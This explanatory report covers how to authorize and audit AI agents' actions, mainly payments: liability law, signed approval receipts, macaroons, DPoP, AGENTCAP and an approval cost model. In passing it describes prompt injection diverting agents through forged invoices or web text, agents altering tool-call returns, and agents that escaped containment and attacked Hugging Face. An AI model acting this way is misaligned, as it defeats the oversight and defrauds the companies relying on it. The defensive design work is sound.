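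The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps much of the burden on banks. In a dispute over refunding a defrauded consumer, the bank would have to prove that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. It would first have to ask the consumer what happened, and it couldn't treat silence alone as proof. If the bank failed to require strong authentication when legally required to, it would bear the loss unless the payer had committed fraud.

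American law handles business payments differently. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith, the bank can treat an order as the customer's even if the customer didn't authorize it. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff, systems or another source it controlled. A company whose AI agent sent the order would probably find that hard to prove.

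The choice of approval method can decide who is held responsible. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*, thieves used an employee's stolen login to take $440,000 from a Missouri company. The company had twice declined the bank's offer of dual control, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for the bank.

Under amendments drafted in 2022 and adopted by many states, requiring an order to come from a known email address is not by itself a security procedure. An approval link differs somewhat, because the bank or company sends a secret to a known address. Still, a company that relies on links can't assume that a court would find them commercially reasonable for large payments.

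These rules mainly cover unauthorized payments. If the finance manager approved the $48,000 because a forged notice made the account look genuine, the payment was authorized, and the company will usually bear the loss in either system. The new EU regulation would help in some of these cases, because a bank with objective reasons to suspect fraud would have to suspend the payment or bear the loss, and would have to prove that it had complied. An unusual payment would not by itself meet that test.

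### Who signed?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states use, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone relying on the signature can prove this in any way, including by showing how well the security procedure identified the signer.

A name on a screen isn't enough to prove who approved an action if that person disputes it. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group*, a California case from 2014, an employer produced an agreement with the electronic signature of an employee who didn't remember signing it. A company manager testified that the employee had signed but didn't explain how the company knew, for example by showing that only someone with the employee's login and password could have added the name. The employer lost. An approval log that contains only "approved by finance manager" would be open to the same challenge.

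Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature, which requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Courts can't reject other electronic signatures just because they are electronic, so even a click on a link can count as evidence. But whoever relies on the click must persuade the court of what it proves.

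### Why cryptographic proof is not legal proof

Security engineers use "non-repudiation" for evidence so strong that a person can't credibly deny an act. But the law lets people deny a handwritten signature, and whoever relies on the signature normally has to prove that it is genuine. In 2000, Adrian McCullagh, a lawyer, and William Caelli, a computer scientist, argued that the engineers' definition either shifts the burden of proof to the supposed signer or takes away the right to deny the signature.

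Schrock's draft receipt standard calls a signed approval a cryptographic statement and puts legal non-repudiation out of scope. A valid signature shows that someone used a key, but a court may still want to know who had access to the key, what the screen displayed and whether the software worked.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the harm that can follow when an accuser's computer records shift the burden of proof. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran local branches, relying on shortfalls reported by its faulty accounting software, Horizon. One possible failing listed at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) was that prosecutors made defendants prove they were not responsible for losses Horizon suggested. The prosecutors should have had to prove that there was a loss and that the defendant must have caused it. In 2019, the High Court found that staff at the software's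 supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge.

An approval log has a similar weakness if the company accusing the finance manager also controls the log. Agents can also make a log unreliable by altering what their tool calls return. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of agents that had escaped containment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had done this in about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed.

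The researchers' remedy is to give the other side evidence as events happen. Their software records each tool call and each approval decision, including who or what made the decision and which exact call it covered. After every new record, it computes

h = H(records 1 to n),

where H is a hash function and n is the number of records so far. It signs h and sends it to the user. If the agent's provider later changes the third record, the hash of the altered log will no longer match the one the user received. The software also stores hashes on a public blockchain from time to time, for users who don't keep their copies. A provider that fails to produce the matching log within three days of a complaint loses the dispute.

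In tests on three sets of agent tasks, this system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other key details as structured data instead of chat text. A company should therefore store each approval as its own record, with the action's exact arguments, and not rely on a manager's chat message.

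The hashes show only that nobody changed the log after the software wrote it. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installed the software correctly and that the agent can't fabricate approvals. The finance manager would benefit from receiving a signed copy of each decision when making it, because a later dispute then wouldn't depend entirely on the company's files.

### Draft standards for approval receipts

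Several proposals would let a bank or auditor check such a copy without trusting the company's software. In Schrock's design, the manager signs a record of the exact payment, the agent that requested it, the version of the company's approval policy and an expiry time. The finished receipt also proves that the approval has been used and that the receipt appears in a tamper-evident log. Anyone with the right public keys can check the receipt offline. Managers also sign refusals, so a manager who rejected the $48,000 payment could prove it.

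The receipt records an identifier for the approver rather than a verified identity. A directory links that identifier to a key, and the draft leaves it to the company to establish who the person is. A service provider that controlled the directory couldn't forge the manager's signature, but it could enroll its own key under the manager's name. Schrock therefore requires the company to sign the directory with the company's own key. If the provider runs the directory, an administrator at the company or several existing approvers must also sign each new entry.

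*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) focuses on what the manager saw. The phone signs a hash of the action and a hash of the text it displayed, and the payments service must refuse an approval that lacks the text hash. In Schrock's design, the hash of the display is optional. Thallapelly warns that even a valid hash of the text doesn't prove comprehension or consent in the legal sense. The phone also reports whether its own software is intact, but the signed token can't prove that the report is true.

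Two other drafts attach evidence to an agent's permissions. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would put evidence of the user's consent inside the token that an agent presents to other services. The Delegation Receipt Protocol, a draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) website, has the user sign the limits of the agent's task before it starts. If the manager had signed permission to pay suppliers up to $50,000 each, the receipt would show who set that limit, but not that the manager saw this payment.

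| Draft | What the signed evidence covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schrock's receipts | One action and the policy that applied to it | Individual draft; the version of August 16, 2026 expires on February 17, 2027 |
| Thallapelly's OASNT | One action and the text displayed | August 2026 version expires on February 16, 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues' audit trail | The user's consent to an agent's access | March 2026 version was due to expire on September 18, 2026 |
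| Delegation Receipt Protocol | The limits of an agent's task | Internet-Draft, at least its eleventh version |

None of these designs is an adopted standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its author updates it. Schrock's draft had no formal standing in the IETF's publication process in August 2026. A company can use these designs now but can't expect its bank or auditor to have software that reads the receipts.

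### The moral crumple zone

Better evidence about approvers may also help a company blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology and the company behind it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

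One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators thought the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them. A finance manager who approves the prompt "Pay supplier invoice?" similarly has little information about the payment. A security-key signature would make the manager easier to blame but would not add any information to the prompt.

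Sometimes the operator shares the fault with others. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticized Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

This is a serious objection to ending an investigation at the named approver, but a weak reason not to record names. Without a name, the company can't ask the manager what the screen showed, and it may blame whoever seems most likely. The company should also record the conditions in which the manager decided, such as how many requests arrived that day and whether the page showed that the account was new. Schrock's receipts identify the version of the approval policy. If the company also records who wrote that policy, an investigator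 can hold its author responsible for a limit that made no sense.

### The privacy cost

Such detailed logs reduce the privacy of the people in them. They can reveal when a manager works, which device they use and how long they take over each decision. A company could use reading times to find approvals that nobody read, but also to rank its staff. In Europe, data protection law requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary, which is hard to reconcile with logs that nobody can delete.

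Hua and colleagues keep full records private and publish only their hashes. A company could likewise put a random approver number in each receipt, store the list of names separately and consult it only when someone disputes a payment. Schrock's format would allow this, although the identifier in its own example, "jchen-controller," reveals a name and a job. The numbers would still count as personal data because the company can link them to people, but an outside auditor could check a year of receipts without learning when particular employees work.

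The company also has to decide how long to keep the names. Deleting them after a month would limit surveillance, but PSD2 generally gives bank customers 13 months to report an unauthorized payment. A manager accused in the tenth month might need the deleted record to show that someone else had approved the payment.

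## How can the two be combined, and which actions need which?

The usual way to combine the two is to have a verified person approve an action, which then gives the agent a narrow, short-lived token to carry it out. For example, the finance manager might touch a security key to approve the $48,000 payment, and the agent would then receive a token that allows only that payment and expires at 5 p.m. The company has a record of who approved the payment, and the payments service only has to check the token.

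A gateway that makes the payment itself, as ASU does, doesn't need to give the agent a token. Tokens help when another company's service carries out the action, or when several agents share the work. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give the example of a trip from Los Angeles to Paris on a budget of $5,000. The user describes the trip to a coordinating agent called Atlas. Atlas gives a flight agent a token for reserving seats worth up to $1,500, and similar tokens to hotel and restaurant agents. These tokens let the agents hold reservations but not pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas cancels the "hold" tokens and issues short-lived "book" tokens for specific amounts.

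The user's approval protects the money only if Atlas can't issue the tokens that authorize booking by itself. Atlas should therefore start with permission only to hold reservations, and the user should sign the permission to pay with a key that Atlas can't use. If Atlas had permission to book from the start, text on a hotel's website could cause it to skip the user's approval.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that suits this design. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it, and nobody can remove a caveat afterwards.

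Macaroons rely on HMAC, a calculation that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key. Suppose the payments service has a secret root key, K, and issues a macaroon that the company's accounts software narrows to a single supplier and amount:

s₀ = HMAC(K, macaroon number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "account = 4417209836")

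s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount at most $48,000")

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The agent receives the macaroon's number, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁.

The agent could add an expiry time by using s₂ as the key for one more line and replacing s₂ with the result. It couldn't remove the $48,000 limit, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. Adding "amount at most $90,000" wouldn't help either, because the payments service requires every caveat to be true. When the agent tries to pay, the service repeats the chain from K and checks that it ends in the agent's value. It then checks the payment against each caveat.

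The service also has to record which macaroons it has accepted, because using a macaroon doesn't change it.

### Requiring the finance manager's approval

The payments service can check an amount or a time by itself, but it can't tell whether the finance manager has approved. For this, Birgisson and colleagues invented the third-party caveat, which the agent can satisfy only with proof from another service. In the invoice case, that would be an approval service that checks the manager's login and security key:

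1. The accounts software creates a random key, R. It encrypts R for the approval service, together with the condition "the finance manager has approved paying $48,000 to account 4417209836."
2. The software adds this package to the macaroon as a caveat. It includes a second copy of R, encrypted with the macaroon's current HMAC value, and then extends the chain to cover both. The payments service can recompute that value later, but the agent never receives it.
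3. The agent sends the package to the approval service, which decrypts it and shows the payment to the manager.
4. The manager logs in, reads the details and touches the security key to approve.
5. The approval service uses R to create a second macaroon, called a discharge, which proves that the manager met the condition. It can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry time ten minutes away.
6. The agent ties the discharge to the first macaroon by hashing their final values together, then sends both to the payments service.
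7. The payments service recovers R, checks both chains and every caveat, and makes the payment.

The agent carries every message but can't forge the discharge, because it never has R. If the agent contacts a fake payments service by mistake, Step 6 prevents that service from reusing the manager's approval with a macaroon of its own.

The payments service doesn't learn who approved, and it needs no direct relationship with the approval service. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes the general point that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Flanagan worries that services could use the identifiers passed between them to piece together what a person's agents are doing, such as looking for a new job or managing an illness. With a third-party caveat, the manager's name can stay in the approval service's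 log, where an investigator can find it after a dispute.

A macaroon can also be part of a web address. Birgisson and colleagues describe emailing a link to a private photo that only logged-in members of a certain group can open, even if other people read the email. An approval link could work the same way. A mail scanner that copied the link would have the macaroon but no discharge, so it couldn't approve anything.

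Macaroons are poor evidence in a dispute between companies. Checking one requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons, so a bank could have made any macaroon it shows to an auditor. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this problem. They also concede that the only real advantages of ordinary macaroons over older certificate systems are efficiency and ease of adoption.

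*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) carefully defines what it means for macaroons to be secure and analyzes several ways of building them. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than the cryptography. In a presentation on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them and describes the most common software library as quirky and not widely liked. Still, Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system in which software chooses permissions to suit an agent's task and puts them in macaroons.

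### Tokens that need a key

An ordinary macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it. The remedy is to issue a token that works only for software that can prove it holds a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a standard way to do this, also known as RFC 9449:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it includes the public key and a short proof signed with the private key.
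2. The authorization server issues a token tied to that public key.
3. For each request to the payments service, the software signs a new proof. The proof contains the request's web address and method (such as POST), the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The payments service checks that the proof is recent, matches the request and comes from the key tied to the token. It can also store the unique numbers to reject a proof that someone sends twice.

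A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the private key. This is useful for agents because anything a language model reads may end up in a log or in a message to a stranger. Subramanian and Sengupta keep the keys in a separate program, which they call a wallet. The model can request a signature from the wallet but never sees a key.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request, which is where a payment request usually puts the payee and amount. Fett and colleagues deliberately kept the proof small and rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest, but they allow designers to sign more. A company could add the digest of the approved payment. The OAuth working group at the IETF is also discussing HTTP Message Signatures, which can cover a hash of the body, though Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing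 a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

In one of Fett and colleagues' examples, a bank employee makes a batch of proofs dated in the future, copies them to another machine and uses them later to bypass the bank's audit controls. The bank can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from its server.

Hostile code inside the agent's software can still produce valid proofs while it runs. So can an agent acting on a forged invoice, because its token and key are genuine. DPoP protects against the use of stolen tokens but not against a confused deputy. It also doesn't identify the finance manager, because the key belongs to the software.

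### AGENTCAP's rules for issuing tokens

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, aim to stop deceived agents by issuing a separate token for each tool call. A policy engine, which is ordinary software following written rules, decides whether to issue the token. A gateway checks the token again before the tool runs. For a payment, it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token number and audit record | 8841, linked to log entry 20977 |
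| Agent and session | The invoice agent, in Monday's run |
| Action and resource | Write, to the bank account's transfers |
| Declared intent | Pay a bill |
| Agent's trust score | 0.86 |
| Time of issue and expiry | 4:10:00 p.m. to 4:10:30 p.m. |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Permissions the agent must already hold | Check the balance |
| Permissions it may not combine | Other financial changes |

An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session, but the token must be strictly attenuated. The new token must cover the same action and resource, can't have a larger call budget or a later expiry, and must allow fewer further handovers than the original.

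The policy engine also checks where important arguments came from. In the sample banking policy, a payment's recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions. AGENTCAP would block the $48,000 payment to the new account because the account number came only from an invoice.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested this on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of tasks that try to divert an agent:

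| Model and test | Attack success, without and with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

These are strong results for a check that takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. Without attacks, AGENTCAP reduced the share of tasks completed by 2 to 7 percentage points. The researchers ran each test only once and left attackers who adapt to the defense for future work. They also wrote the policies after reading descriptions of the tools and the legitimate tasks. A company can't describe every legitimate task in advance, so its policies would probably block more good requests or leave more gaps. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded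 through tool arguments that the policy didn't protect.

A strict policy also needs a person who can make exceptions. AGENTCAP starts each agent with a trust score of 0.8, cuts the score by 30% after each refused call, and raises it by 1% of the distance to 1 after each normal call. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With these settings, one refused call would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could send money again.

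A company could combine AGENTCAP, whose tests involve no human approval, with an identity-bound approval. The policy engine would allow routine payments to accounts on file and refuse payments to the new account. Someone would then phone the supplier, and a verified approver would add the account to the trusted records. If the approval produced the token, the company should add the payment's digest to the token, because AGENTCAP's token has no field for a payee or an amount.

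### When circumstances change after approval

If the payments service checks tokens without contacting anyone else, it will accept one until it expires, even if the company has since learned that the bank details are false. Subramanian and Sengupta consider several ways to cancel a token early:

- The company can issue tokens that last about five minutes and refuse to renew them.
- The service can check every grant in the chain that led to the token, which takes longer when more agents have passed it on.
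- The company can publish a cryptographic summary of all valid tokens for services to check against, but this is complex to manage.

They think an online check is usually worth the delay. That seems right for payments, since a fraction of a second adds little when a manager already spends 40 seconds on an approval. Their design is a proposal and has no test results yet.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) keep authority in a graph instead of fixing it in a token. The graph connects people, agents and resources through relationships such as "may pay from" and "has delegated to." The invoice agent may pay only if the manager may pay, the manager has delegated this to the agent, and the payment falls within the delegated scope. Each relationship can carry a condition, such as an expiry time. The system checks the graph at every request, so if the manager leaves and an administrator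 removes the manager's right to pay, the agent loses it too.

This design handles rules about a person's current job, which Leichter thought tokens handled badly. But the company must keep the graph available and up to date, and anyone who can edit it can grant authority. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and measure how much time it adds on large synthetic examples.

### Competing drafts

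A company can already build the hybrid from published standards such as OAuth, DPoP and step-up authentication. Several groups want a standard designed for agents, but they disagree about whether to extend OAuth or replace it. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two independent proposals are both named AAuth.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a protocol in which every agent has a cryptographic identity that any service can verify without registering the agent first. A "person server" represents the user behind the agent. The protocol's security considerations include the danger that an agent controls the consent screen, which is also why a trusted display is necessary.

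The other AAuth, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, extends OAuth. *AAuth* (White, 2025), an earlier draft, lets an agent request the user's consent and give a reason. The approval screen should leave out that reason or mark it as untrusted, as with any explanation from an agent.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) comes closest to joining the approval and the token. In its example, a user tells an agent to "add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent turns this into a precise proposal, which the server displays as adding items under $50 during a promotion. When the user confirms, the server issues and signs a token containing the displayed text, the time and a record of the click. An investigator could then see whether the user gave a vague instruction or the agent misread a clear one.

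The sample policy that the token enforces limits each transaction to $50 but doesn't mention a cart or the number of purchases. This example shows how the displayed text and the enforced rule can differ. The server should generate both from the same data.

| Proposal | Approach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt's AAuth | A new protocol | Individual draft, version 11, expires March 29, 2027; also an input to work at the OpenID Foundation |
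| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | An extension of OAuth | Internet-Draft |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | A guide to combining existing standards | In progress in an IETF working group on software identity |
| Liu and colleagues' Agent Operation Authorization | A token that records what the user saw | The February 2026 version expired on August 31 |

AIMS, described in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), may be the easiest for companies to adopt because it applies standards already in wide use instead of defining new protocols.

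### How often do people say yes?

Every design that relies on a person needs that person to refuse bad requests, but people rarely refuse. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove that they were careless, because if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Reading a payment request is a different task, but harmful requests are probably even rarer than 1 in 100, and a reviewer who hasn't seen one for months may stop expecting them.

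People do pay attention to some prompts. A 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. A company may therefore get better decisions from a few specific warnings than from many vague ones.

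To reduce consent fatigue, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* recommends that companies manage tool permissions centrally instead of asking users to authorize each tool. The hybrid can also reduce prompts. The finance manager could review a list of 20 invoices on Monday and approve one token, valid until Friday, for those payments to the accounts on file. This works if the list shows every payment. If the manager instead approves "up to $100,000 for suppliers this week," the agent will choose payments that the manager never saw.

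### What does each approval cost?

Stronger approval takes more time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose a company's agents make 200 requests a day, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute. The times and miss rates below are illustrative assumptions. A "miss" is any harmful request that gets through, whether because the approver overlooked the problem or because a stranger used the link.

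| | Approval link | Security key | Two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time per request | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Harmful requests missed | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| Daily cost of reviewers' time | $33 | $133 | $267 |
| Daily total if each harm costs $20,000 | $1,233 | $933 | $747 |
| Daily total if each harm costs $200 | $45 | $141 | $271 |

The totals come from

daily cost = 200 × (t × $1 + 0.001 × m × H),

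where t is the time per request in minutes, m is the share of harmful requests missed, and H is the cost of each harm. Two approvers are cheapest when each harm costs $20,000, and the link is cheapest of the three when it costs $200.

Requiring no approval is cheapest when each harm costs less than about $240. Above that, the link is cheapest up to $5,000 per harm, the security key from there to about $8,300, and two approvers beyond that. For example, with no gate, the company would lose an average of $40 a day to $200 harms, which is less than the $45 cost of using links.

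These thresholds depend heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, each threshold is ten times higher, so the company should use links up to $50,000. The 12% miss rate for two approvers is based on the assumption that slightly more than half of each person's 20% miss rate has a shared cause. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 4%.

Most companies have a mix of low-stakes and high-stakes requests. Suppose 180 of the 200 could each cause $200 of harm and the other 20 could each cause $20,000. Using links for everything would cost about $164 a day, and using two approvers for everything would cost about $319. Using links for the 180 and two approvers for the 20 would cost about $115. The savings may be larger than this, because people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully.

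The model leaves out losses from delay, which could be large if the second approver is on vacation. It also uses only averages, so a company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss should guard against one more strongly than the average would justify.

A new bank account raises the chance that the $48,000 payment is fraudulent well above 1 in 1,000. If 1 such request in 50 is fraudulent, the expected loss after two approvers is still about $115. A ten-minute phone call to the supplier costs $10, so it is worth making even if it catches only one in ten of the remaining frauds.

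### Sorting the actions

The cost of a mistake depends partly on whether anyone can undo it, so a company can sort its agent's actions by consequence:

| Action | What happens if it is wrong | Reasonable approval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply or search company records | Someone corrects the draft | None, but keep a log |
| Publish a routine web page | Someone takes it down | Link |
| Confirm a delivery date with a vendor | Someone phones to rearrange it | Link |
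| Pay a supplier at the account on file | The money may be hard to recover | Login and security key |
| Delete customer records | The data is gone unless there is a backup | Login and security key; two people if the backups go too |
| Change bank details or grant administrator access | Many later actions may be harmful | Two people, each with a login and security key |

Approval links work best for people outside the company. A customer who has to create an account to accept a quote may give up, and the company probably couldn't verify the customer's identity well anyway. But if an outside auditor has to approve large payments, enrolling the auditor's security key first is worth the effort.

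Changes to access deserve stronger approval than their immediate effects suggest. Granting an agent administrator rights does no immediate harm, but the agent could then delete records or name its own approvers. The cost model should therefore include everything the new permission allows.

The category of an action can also be misleading. A web page is easy to take down, but if it contains a customer's medical records, someone may copy them before it is removed. The approval rule has to depend on what the page contains as well as on the act of publishing.

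Companies can also make actions easier to undo, so that a simpler approval is enough. An agent's "delete" command could move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days, and emptying it sooner would require a security key. A company could hold a payment to a new account for a day, which would give it time to call the real supplier and confirm the account.
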